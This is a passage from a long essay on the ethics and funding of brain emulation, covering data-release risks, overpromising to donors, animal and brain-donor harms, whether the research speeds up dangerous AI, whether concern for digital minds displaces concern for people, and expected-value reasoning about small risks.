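The size of the files offers less protection than it seems to, because a finished model is far smaller than the images used to build it. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, the raw images of a mouse brain would occupy about 500 petabytes, which very few people could store. Scaling down the memory estimate for a human model gives roughly 1 to 2.5 terabytes for a mouse model, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

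Other sciences have also produced information that could be used to do harm. Researchers published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and critics worried that someone could use it to rebuild the virus. Data from a collider carries no comparable danger, and the plans for a fusion plant are of little use to anyone who can't afford to build one. The danger arises when the information is most of what a person needs to do harm. A large budget increases it only by buying more complete data.

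Most neuroscientists strongly favour open data, for good reasons. Outsiders couldn't properly check Eon's claims about its fly because the company had published too little. When recordings are shared, fewer laboratories also have to repeat the same experiment on new animals. Astera promises to release its results, data, code and methods as they come, and BRAIN's archives already hold nearly 12 petabytes across nine repositories, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025).

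Funders could publish the recordings and the maps of single regions but let only approved researchers use a complete, runnable model of a mammal. Geneticists already handle much human genetic data this way. Approval would slow some honest researchers down, and a thief could still copy the file. But a laboratory can publish a restricted model later, and publication can't be undone.

### Promises to donors and patients

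Untapped Ventures told its readers about Eon's two-year target for a mouse emulation. It also wrote, incorrectly, that scientists had recently completed a map of a mouse brain, with about 75 million neurons. The map covers only a cubic millimetre, with less than 0.2 percent of the brain's neurons. A reader who believed the post would think the hardest part of the mapping was over.

Eon raised $3.5 million, which is 0.35 percent of the lowest cost estimate for a mouse emulation and 3.5 percent of Schons's optimistic price for the map alone. The sum isn't absurd, because a seed round only has to pay for the first steps, but the deadline is much harder to defend.

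Exaggeration is a familiar problem in expensive science. Since the 1950s, for example, supporters of fusion have been promising commercial power within a few decades. But engineers can settle whether a fusion plant produces more power than it uses by measuring it. There is no agreed test for a faithful emulation. A company could claim that its emulation is conscious, or that it is the same person whose brain was copied, and nobody could show otherwise.

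How serious the wrong is depends mainly on who believes the promise. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail. A charitable donor might have paid for a clinic instead. A dying patient could lose far more than a billionaire who wastes $100 million. If she thinks emulation is twenty years away, she might spend her family's savings on preserving her brain, or choose to die sooner so that it is in better condition.

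The Human Brain Project suggests that outside critics can correct a bad promise if they have some power over the money. The critics who wrote the letter could appeal to the Commission, which answered to taxpayers. Astera's researchers answer to Astera, which also plans to share its work only outside traditional journals. Astera expects this to make publishing faster and more open, and it may well make the work easier to check. But no editor will be able to refuse a paper until its claims match its data, so Astera will need another way to get hostile experts to read it.

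Before the work begins, a donor who wanted to be accountable could publish the milestones and say what would make them stop funding it. They could also pay someone independent to judge whether the researchers met the milestones. None of this requires the donor to understand neuroscience, and it would cost very little compared with the research.

### Private donors and public priorities

Astera has committed about $160 million a year, half of what BRAIN received in 2025. McCaleb and Chou (2026) write in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that they chose Astera's two fields partly because "we personally know them well". Choosing familiar fields is sensible because it helps them avoid wasting money on projects they can't judge, but it is a poor way to find out what the public needs most.

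Rich people fund brain research, as they do fusion companies and telescopes. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's organisation committed $500 million to a neuroscience and AI institute at Harvard (*Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute*, Harvard Magazine, 2021). The Allen Institute has $400 million in commitments over 14 years for treating diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's (Rice, *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*, 2026). The size of the sum matters especially here, because a donor who gives $1 billion can hire many of the best people in a small field and change what scientists work on, which a donor who gives $10,000 can't do.

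McCaleb and Chou reply that public funders and private markets neglect work that is risky, slow or unpopular. BRAIN's recent history gives them some support, because its unstable budget makes a ten-year experiment hard to plan. The budget fell by 53 percent between 2023 and 2025. The Transmitter put the 2026 total at $429 million while the bill was still pending, and Congress passed the spending package in early 2026, according to SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But $195 million of the $429 million comes from a law whose funding ends after 2026. The Transmitter reported that 150 organisations had asked Congress for $468 million to fill the gap.

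Brain-inspired AI is one of four priorities in the research plan that BRAIN published in August 2025, so private donors aren't imposing this research on an unwilling public. The plan also commits BRAIN to studying the ethical, legal and social implications as the research proceeds, and private funders could easily do the same.

Funding brain emulation differs from ordinary philanthropy because a suffering emulation may have no way of telling anyone. When a foundation neglects a disease, the patients and their families can complain, and journalists can interview them.

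### Animals and brain donors

Emulation research harms living animals whether or not emulation ever works. Researchers at Astera plan to put tiny implants in the brains of mice, record their neurons as they run mazes, and later extend the experiments to monkeys and people. Brain mapping will also kill many worms, fish and flies, though these are the animals whose sentience is most in doubt.

Brain emulation research, like nearly all medical research, involves harm to animals, which fusion and particle physics do not. Ethics boards already review experiments on mice and monkeys. These harms usually grow with the budget, because more money pays for more experiments. They are also a reason to be careful about promises. A monkey experiment that looks justified as a step towards curing depression looks less justified if the cure depends on an emulation that nobody knows how to build.

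Human brain donors need different protection. Someone who leaves her brain to science today probably imagines researchers studying slices of it. If wiring holds memories, a complete map might one day let strangers read some of hers, or run a copy of her. She can't withdraw consent once she is dead, and nobody could take back the map once it was shared. BRAIN's plan lists privacy, ownership and consent among the special problems of brain data. Donors could be asked to consent separately to study, publication and emulation, with no answer on emulation counting as a refusal.

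Scanning donated brains raises privacy concerns similar to those raised by genetic databases, except that a genome can't be used to create a person with the donor's memories. These concerns don't depend on how much a project spends, since scanning even one brain would raise them.

### Whether the research speeds up dangerous AI

Some people who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity oppose emulation research for a reason that has nothing to do with the emulation's welfare. They accept that a complete human emulation might be extremely helpful, since it would be a person who could think faster and improve herself, and who might find a way to prevent the disaster. They object to what researchers would have to learn first:

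1. Nobody will go from no emulation to a complete one in a single step. Some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others, so there will be years of partial success.
2. Partial success could mean an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over weeks, or of how the cortex learns, without a copy of anybody's mind.
3. If these partial results make machines no more capable, the researchers are probably still far from an emulation. If they do, AI companies will use them.
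4. A company needs only the parts that make a system more capable. It has no reason to copy the parts that make people kind or cautious.
5. Most projects will stall before they finish, so the usual result is more dangerous AI and no emulation.

Opponents also expect researchers to fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, and object that the result might behave like a human for only 30 seconds before drifting, because it would learn through an algorithm trained to be useful. They argue that each gap filled this way would make the system more capable without making it more human, and would show AI companies how to make their own systems more capable.

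Let *p* be the chance that a project finishes, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm its partial results do whether or not it finishes. The claim is then that the project is worth funding only if *pB* is greater than *H*. If *p* is 5 percent, a complete emulation would have to do more than 20 times as much good as the partial results do harm.

Opponents of funding brain emulation compare it with AI safety research. They say researchers trying to make advanced AI safe had to work on AI to understand it, and ended up making it more capable without solving the safety problem. Nuclear physics is a more familiar comparison. The physicists who studied fission in the 1930s were also learning how to build a bomb. Particle colliders don't seem to raise the same worry today.

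The third step is the most doubtful. Brains run on chemistry and use about 20 watts, and it isn't obvious that a detailed model of a synapse would help a company whose systems work quite differently. If human-level AI arrives as early as the LessWrong assessment predicts, partial emulations will probably come too late to do much harm.

Astera has promised $1 billion on the assumption that brain research will improve AI, and it intends to publish what it finds, so any company could use the findings. McCaleb told Forbes that a system that worked more like a human brain would be easier to understand than today's models. He also thinks they lack planning, decision-making and motivation. If he is right on both points, his research could make AI easier to understand while adding the abilities that would make a badly designed system most dangerous. His case for safety therefore depends on whether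 a system that partly resembles a brain would also have human values, and opponents have a strong argument that it would not.

They allow some exceptions. Wiring maps may be fairly safe, because they show how neurons connect but not how the brain learns. An emulation that couldn't learn might also be useful and comparatively easy to build. And if somebody else had already discovered the dangerous parts, an emulation project would have little left to reveal.

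The worst budget for brain emulation is one large enough to produce powerful partial results but too small to complete the job, because a tiny project discovers nothing dangerous and an enormous one might finish. The LessWrong calculation found that $10 million would do far more good per dollar than $1 billion, but it left out harm from unfinished work. A funder who takes that harm seriously can't avoid it just by giving less. She would do better to fund brain maps and not research on learning, though an emulation that never learned would disappoint most of the people who want one.

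### Why control is easiest when least is known

David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive. Emulation is still young, and a handful of funders could quickly agree on conditions for funding it.

Funders of brain emulation would have to commit their money without knowing whether an emulated mouse can suffer. Physicists were in a much better position in 2008, when some people feared that CERN's new collider would create black holes and destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. No natural experiment like this exists for emulations. The best evidence about an emulated mouse would come from running one, and by then a laboratory would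 have investors who wanted a return and rivals who knew that it could be done.

Early conditions will sometimes be wrong. A funder might forbid something harmless, such as modelling a mouse's whole cortex, and so delay epilepsy research for years. This is a reason to start with grant conditions, which a funder can change at its next meeting, and to wait for more evidence before passing permanent laws. Critics of the Human Brain Project succeeded partly because they complained in its first year, when most of the money was still unspent.

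Nobody seems to be preparing such conditions on any scale. Zanichelli and colleagues' long list of possible projects for funders includes workshops, prizes, lobbying and a study of potential markets, but nothing on the ethics of emulation. They describe the list as incomplete, and their full report deliberately omits ethics and consciousness because it is a technical document. A donor with $100,000 could pay for the missing work now, for about the price of one of the proposed workshops.

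## Whether concern for digital minds takes concern away from people

Critics who call digital minds a distraction often think that when people start to worry about machines that might feel, they care less about other people or do less to help them. Researchers could test for this alleged effect, called displacement.

To show that concern for digital minds takes concern away from people, researchers would need to find a fall in attention, support or money for people, and then show that concern for digital minds caused it. For example, a newspaper might run a week of articles about emulated mice and print fewer than usual about badly paid data workers. That is displacement if the editor cut the articles on data workers to make room, but not if she cut the football reports instead or the data workers weren't in the news that week.

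*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds two gaps in a similar complaint, that warnings about human extinction increase hype and investment in AI and so distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to develop AI then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings had attracted the money, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Critics of concern for digital minds also need to show what that concern has caused, and that people have been neglected as a result. The success of chatbots could easily have increased both interest in machine consciousness and the harm that AI does to workers, without either causing the other.

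### The nearest experiment

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about the harm AI does now. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

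Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's present dangers or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The warnings made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale in Study 1, and 0.25 points higher in Study 3. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. For the most part they didn't:

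| Rating of AI's present harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines when first tested | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the first +0.18 is statistically significant after adjustment for the many hypotheses tested. The −0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that suggests displacement, and it narrowly misses the usual cut-off, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

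This is good evidence against one kind of distraction, but Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings that AI could kill everybody, which are still about harm to people. Concern for an emulated mouse is not about people, so it might be more likely to compete with concern for them. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after people had read a few headlines, and a lasting change in what people talk about or give money to could take years. The researchers did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and to rate the importance of other social issues, but their main results are the ratings of AI.

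Prolific's users aren't typical of the public either. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey to 1,510 American Prolific users and a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults in late 2024. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. The headlines might still have affected both groups in the same way, but nobody has checked.

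Institutions could behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but adds that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between two concerns even if voters hold both.

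### Is moral concern a fixed amount?

Psychologists often picture the beings a person cares about as a "moral circle", with family near the centre and strangers, animals and objects further out. If each person has a fixed amount of concern, adding emulated mice at the edge of the circle must leave less for those already inside it.

Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, reviewed evidence on whether concern for one group takes concern away from another. Some studies have found that feeling socially connected can make people more likely to dehumanise outsiders, and that thinking about caring for their own group makes them more hostile to outsiders who seem threatening. But defenders of empathy argue that it depends on motivation and doesn't run out as time and money do. People can also love their own group without hating anyone else.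 Graham and colleagues leave the dispute for future experiments to settle.

Most of the evidence cited for a trade-off shows that concern for close people reduces concern for distant ones. Critics of digital minds would need evidence of the reverse effect, in which concern for something very distant reduces concern for people. A father who is protective of his children may well distrust strangers, but it doesn't follow that giving to a donkey sanctuary would make him care less about his children.

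The review also notes that people tend to narrow their moral circles when they feel threatened. Headlines about extinction are threatening, and a story about a suffering mouse probably isn't, so the two could affect readers' concern for others in opposite ways. This is another reason to be careful about applying Hoes and Gilardi's results to digital minds.

Whether an experiment finds a trade-off depends a great deal on how the researchers ask the question. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, asked 131 people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, ranging from their immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative people tended to give a larger share to humans, with a correlation of 0.32. A fixed number forces people to trade one group off against another, so the researchers let another 263 people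 hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14, and political views didn't predict the number of units people gave to either humans or nonhumans.

Suppose Ann has 100 points and gives 60 to her family, 30 to strangers and 10 to animals. Then she reads about emulated mice and decides that they deserve 5. Because the total is fixed, she has to take those points from other groups, even if she cares about every group as much as before. She might take all 5 from the animals and none from people. If she could instead rate each group separately from 0 to 3, she could give the mice a 1 without changing her other ratings.

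Law, Bae and colleagues used both methods in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They were responding to a meme based on a chart from the 2019 paper. Right-wing commentators had used the chart to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families, and so had the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Dolan's *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (2026).

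The researchers first analysed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and four Prolific samples totalling 3,201 people. Participants had rated each being separately on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes the scale as measuring degrees of concern, from recognising a being's basic rights to feeling deep personal obligations towards it. In the national sample, people who rated human outsiders highly also tended to rate their own relatives highly. In the Prolific samples, liberals had larger moral circles because they showed more concern for marginalised people and the environment, and they cared no less about their friends and families.

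The 899 people in the third sample completed the free ratings and then divided 100 points. The free ratings again showed no trade-off. Because the total was fixed at 100 points, giving more to distant beings meant giving less to others. Liberals gave more than conservatives did to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, but every political group put family and friends first.

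These studies count against the idea that anyone who cares about distant beings must care less about people. They are weaker evidence about digital minds, because the distant beings included foreigners and coral reefs as well as supercomputers, and caring about foreigners is caring about people. Conservatives in the Prolific samples showed slightly more concern for AI than liberals did, which suggests that concern for AI doesn't simply follow concern for nature. People also differ in which outsiders they favour, and some value ecosystems above human strangers.

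Free ratings have their own bias, because respondents don't have to give anything up to rate a group highly. Some people give high marks to everything on a questionnaire, which would make concern for relatives and concern for outsiders appear to rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing different people also can't show how one person's concern for others would change if they started to care about emulations. Ann might care more than her neighbour about both humans and animals, and still give less to a food bank after joining a campaign for digital mice.

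### What the public thinks of digital minds

Concern for digital minds could displace concern for people on a large scale only if many people took digital minds seriously. Many Americans already do, at least in surveys. In the representative sample from late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17 percent believed sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent said they didn't and 38 percent were unsure. On another 2024 question, about whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 40 percent weren't sure.

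Respondents were much more willing to prevent sentient AI than to give it rights. In 2024, 66 percent of the representative sample supported a ban on developing it, up from 62 percent in 2023 and 58 percent in 2021. In the 2023 survey, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38 percent supported legal rights for it. People might support a ban because they fear sentient machines, don't want the machines to suffer, or want engineers to work on something more useful. The surveys don't show that concern for AI reduced concern for people.

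Those questions were about AI in general. The most relevant study on emulations is an experiment by Allen and Caviola, described in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024). Participants had a short conversation with a language model instructed to argue that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming an ordinary one. The conversation significantly increased the moral concern they expressed for digital humans. Researchers could use the same method to test whether concern for living people changes too.

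### Where the money would otherwise have gone

There seems to be no reliable figure for yearly spending on the welfare of digital minds. As a guess, 100 people working on it full time at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. At the same cost per person, emulation would cost under $100 million. Global health aid comes to tens of billions of dollars a year. Even if it were only $20 billion and the whole $20 million came out of it, health aid would fall by 0.1 percent.

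That share is small, but $20 million could still save about 4,000 people if it went to the best malaria charities, which by common estimates save a life for about $5,000. Whether spending it on digital-mind research means fewer lives saved depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money.

A donor who gives $1 million to a research group on digital minds takes nothing from malaria patients if she would otherwise have funded a different group working on AI. If there was a 10 percent chance that she would have given it all to a malaria charity, the grant costs that charity $100,000 in expected donations, enough to save about 20 lives. An organisation that sets separate budgets for AI and global health in advance would probably take the money from other AI work, but it could change those budgets the following year.

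Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened, but the funder often can, because someone there usually knows which application was next on the list. If funders recorded the runner-up for each grant, researchers could see how often funders chose work on digital minds over a project that would have helped people. Researchers would also need to look at how funders set their overall budgets, since a foundation might have cut its health programme before ranking any applications.

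With the same 10 percent chance that the money would otherwise have gone to malaria, funding a $1 billion mouse emulation would mean about 20,000 fewer lives saved on average. Concern for digital minds could even free money for people. Suppose the $1 million grant pays for a study with a 1 percent chance of persuading the funder not to build the mouse emulation. On average, that frees $10 million. If a tenth of it goes to the malaria charity, the charity gains $1 million, compared with the $100,000 it loses on average because of the grant. These odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out any good the emulation would have done, but it shows that spending money on ethics doesn't have to leave less for patients.

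### Legal personhood for software

Critics also fear that companies could use their machines' legal rights to escape blame. Recent American legislation has mostly sought to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising it in 2024. In September 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and make the people who own or use them responsible for the harm they cause.

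There is no well-known case of a company escaping liability because a court treated its software as a person. In the best-known attempt at something similar, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him about C$800. Hardly anybody thinks this customer service chatbot can suffer, so the airline didn't need sympathy for digital minds to try the argument.

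The case and the laws are some evidence that courts and legislators can recognize the danger. They don't show that every court will. A future emulation that can speak for itself and wants to be treated as a person might be a more sympathetic witness for a company than a chatbot.

The Ohio bill also goes further than it needs to. A legislature can make a laboratory pay for any harm its emulation does without declaring that the emulation feels nothing. If the declaration covered brain emulations, it would settle by law a question that scientists can't yet answer, and it could keep an official from limiting painful experiments on an emulated mouse.

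### Testing displacement directly

None of these studies gave people a reason to care about digital minds and then measured whether they did less for other people. The existing evidence makes a large, automatic effect on individuals' concern unlikely. It provides much less information about small effects, and almost none about funders and governments.

An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers would recruit a nationally representative sample and randomly assign people to one of two short conversations with a language model. One would present arguments that emulated animals and humans could suffer. The other would be equally long and engaging but about something unrelated, such as the history of clocks. Afterwards each participant would receive $10 and could keep it, give it to a charity that helps poor people, give it to a group that protects digital minds, or divide it among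 the three.

Participants must be able to keep the money, because otherwise every dollar for digital minds would have to come from the poor, and the experiment would repeat the problem with Ann's 100 points. Suppose the conversation about emulations raises the average gift to digital minds by 50 cents and lowers the average gift to poor people by 10 cents. Then 20 cents of each extra dollar for digital minds would otherwise have gone to the poor, and participants would have kept the other 80 cents. If gifts to the poor also rise, the conversation has made people more generous to both groups.

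The researchers would need about 2,260 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25-cent fall in the average gift to poor people, if gifts typically vary by about $3 from one participant to the next. They should also contact everyone again a month later with a seemingly unrelated survey and another chance to donate. If 30 percent of participants drop out before then, the researchers would need to start with about 3,230 in each group.

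A third group could discuss the suffering of living mice. If that discussion reduced gifts to poor people just as much, the complaint would apply equally to animal charities, and the critics would have to explain why they single out digital minds.

Researchers could follow foundations that start programmes on digital minds and compare their later spending on people with that of similar foundations that don't. They would have to allow for other reasons a foundation might change its spending, such as a new director or a fall in the stock market. There may be too few such foundations for a firm answer, but a handful of cases with full grant records would be better evidence than counts of academic papers on each subject.

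## How to weigh a small chance of a large wrong

A foundation choosing this year between health aid and brain emulation has to decide before scientists settle whether software can suffer. If it pays for an emulated mouse, it will probably wrong nobody, because the project will probably fail and the mouse might feel nothing. But if the project succeeds and the mouse can suffer, people could run it millions of times and cause suffering each time. The foundation has to weigh that possibility against the lives it could almost certainly save through health aid.

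### Three kinds of uncertainty

The funder may be unsure about facts, such as whether the project will succeed and how many copies people will run. She may also be unsure whether a successful emulation would be conscious. Even if she knew it was in pain, she might be unsure about the moral question of how much a mouse's pain matters compared with a child's.

The chance of creating a sentient emulation is the chance that the project succeeds multiplied by the chance that a successful emulation would be sentient. If those chances are 5 percent and 10 percent, the result is 1 in 200. Replacing the 10 percent with the much lower chance that today's fly models are sentient would understate the risk, because a successful project would have made something far more like a living mouse.

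Moral uncertainty enters the sum as a weight. Suppose the funder counts a year of a mouse's suffering as a hundredth of a year of a human's. She might be sure of that figure, or she might think there is a 90 percent chance that the mouse's suffering counts for nothing and a 10 percent chance that it counts for a tenth. The average is a hundredth either way, but some decision rules treat the two cases differently.

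### A funder with $100 million

In this illustrative case the funder has $100 million to give, and all her estimates are invented:

- The programme has a 0.05 chance of producing a running mouse emulation.
- The emulation has a 0.1 chance of being sentient.
- If it is sentient, it suffers for 0.2 of the time.
- A year of its suffering counts for 0.01 of a year of a human's.
- There is a 0.1 chance that her grant made the difference, since the programme might have succeeded or failed without her.

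Multiplied together, these come to one in a million. If people would go on to run *N* mouse-years, the expected harm is *N*/1,000,000 human-years of suffering. (A mouse-year is one copy running for a year of its own time.)

The alternative is health aid. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* lists the average cost of saving a life as $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At those prices, $100 million would save between 18,000 and 29,000 people. Assuming each lived another 50 years, they would gain 0.9 to 1.4 million years of life in total, at a cost of $70 to $110 per year.

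The real cost might be higher for such a large gift. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $125 million going to these four programmes in its 2025 year, so another $100 million would nearly double their funding, and they might run out of places where it could do as much good.

The table compares the expected harm with the aid that would do an equal amount of good. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $7 to $33 for an hour of an emulated mouse.

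| Mouse-years run if the programme succeeds | Expected harm (human-years) | Health aid of equal value | Cost of running the mice at early prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About $1 | $0.6 billion to $2.9 billion |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | $70,000 to $110,000 | $60 trillion to $290 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | $70 million to $110 million | $60 quadrillion to $290 quadrillion |

Preventing the harm is worth about a dollar at 10,000 mouse-years and roughly the funder's whole budget at a trillion. The result depends much more on the number of copies than on the dispute about sentience. Someone certain that the mouse would be sentient would multiply the harm by 10, whereas the bottom row has 100 million times as many mouse-years as the top one.

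Treating a year of suffering as equal and opposite to a year of life is also a moral choice. Many people would give up several ordinary years to avoid one year of agony. If severe suffering is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the harm matches the aid at about 100 billion mouse-years instead of a trillion. Others think no amount of pain in mice could outweigh a child's life. GiveWell (2017) describes valuing different outcomes as one of the most subjective parts of its work. It supported a survey of about 2,000 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana to find out how they would value those outcomes, but mice can't be surveyed.

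### How many copies there could be

A trillion mouse-years would cost hundreds of times the world's annual output at early prices. Computing would have to become a million times cheaper to bring that down to $60 billion, which would take about 40 years if prices halved every two years. Medical research alone probably wouldn't need that many mouse-years. If laboratories ran 100 million emulated mice a year, each for a month, they would take 120 years to reach a billion mouse-years and 120,000 years to reach a trillion. The largest numbers require some other use, such as games or robots with copied mouse brains, or someone who leaves the program running for no good reason.

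Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to count future digital minds, though it includes AI systems of every kind and doesn't require them to feel anything. A system qualifies if it has, or appears to have, some of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller makes one estimate from how people might use such systems and another from the likely supply of computer chips. Together they suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

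Shiller expects most digital minds to be virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games. He also grades how mind-like a system is by scoring five traits from 1 to 3, squaring the total and dividing by 225. An emulated mouse with a 1 for intelligence and a 2 for everything else would get 36 percent. A system with the lowest score for every trait would still get 11 percent, so the grade can't be used as the probability that a system is sentient.

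Shiller expects there to be enough computing power for most uses of AI. But emulations need so much memory that memory could limit their number more than computing power does, so his estimate in the billions is a poor guide to the number of emulated mice. His more useful finding is that the expected number of digital minds depends mostly on unlikely scenarios in which there are a great many.

The funder's case works the same way. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that success leads to 10,000 mouse-years, a 0.9 percent chance that it leads to a billion, and a 0.1 percent chance that it leads to a trillion. The average is just over a billion, and 99 percent of it comes from the least likely outcome. If she would spend $1 to address the risk when planning for the most likely outcome, she would spend about $100,000 when planning for the average.

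A donor may also be unable to do much for the possible victims, even if there are a huge number of them. In *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the scale of the problem extremely large but knows of fewer good opportunities to work on this problem than on its top priorities.

### Adding the benefits of the research

The case so far has left out the reason for funding the programme. Suppose its brain maps and partial models have a 10 percent chance of bringing a better epilepsy treatment forward by five years, and each year gained would give patients a million years of healthy life. The expected benefit is 500,000 years of healthy life, which is substantial but only about half of what health aid would achieve. To match the aid, the chance of success would have to be between 18 and 29 percent.

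The suffering of the mice hardly affects this comparison unless people run hundreds of billions of mouse-years. A billion mouse-years would take only 1,000 years off a benefit of 500,000. So for most plausible numbers of copies, the sick children the money could have saved are a much stronger objection to the grant than the mice.

But the treatment would come from the maps and partial models, so the funder could pay for those and leave out the emulated mouse, whatever her views on the moral status of mice.

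### Expected value and the mugger

All of these sums use expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The best argument for it is that small risks add up when many people take them. Suppose 2,000 funders each take a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each can say that she will probably do no harm, but together they should expect about one disaster.

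Some large funders already reason like this. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an article from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving about the Jones Act, a law that restricts which ships can carry goods between American ports. The article's author calculates that the organisation's usual standards would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early.

Weighing choices by expected value becomes a problem when the chances get much smaller and the stakes much larger. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

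A mugger could try the same thing on a foundation. He threatens to run 10³⁰ emulated mouse-years unless he gets $100 million. The funder thinks there is a one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) chance both that he could do it and that her money would stop him. Using her earlier estimates for sentience, suffering and the weight of a mouse, the expected harm is 200 million human-years. That is about 200 times what the money would achieve in health aid, so she should pay him if she goes by expected value.

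One response is to distrust the estimate, because an astonishing result from a rough calculation is usually better explained by a mistake than by an astonishing opportunity. GiveWell (2017) doesn't take its own cost-effectiveness figures literally and also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. In 2011 it investigated a published estimate it had relied on and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100.

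This is enough to dismiss most real muggers, who have no track record and no evidence. It doesn't fully answer Bostrom's mugger, who can ask Pascal to allow for every possible mistake and then increase the offer.

### Ignoring very small chances

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat any sufficiently small chance as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed this, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. It fits how people ordinarily behave, since hardly anyone tests their breakfast for poison. Smith also argues that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error around zero.

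Monton adds that expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble until the wins and losses average out, but each of us lives only once. A foundation that makes one $100 million grant for brain emulation is in a similar position.

Philosophers who would ignore probabilities below some cut-off have put it anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. The chance that the funder's grant leads to a sentient mouse is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, so she could not ignore it under any of these cut-offs. But the chance that it leads to a trillion mouse-years of a sentient mouse is 1 in 2 million. A cut-off of one in ten thousand would exclude that scenario, and with it 99 percent of the expected harm, while a cut-off of one in ten quadrillion would include it. Nobody has a good argument for any particular cut-off.

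The funder could also exclude a risk from consideration by describing it more finely. She could divide "a trillion mouse-years" into thousands of narrower possibilities, each with a more exact number, until the probability of each fell below the cut-off.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Suppose you have $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. Another is studying how to build computers out of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. Supporting the research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many people to live blissful lives as software. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) calls this choice Dyson's Wager and observes that expected value favours the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

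The philosopher Wilkinson uses "Fanaticism" to mean that, for any good *v* and any chance *ε* above zero, however small, there is some prize *V* so large that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Only differences in value matter, so the claim also covers a donor choosing between saving a life and slightly reducing the chance of vast suffering.

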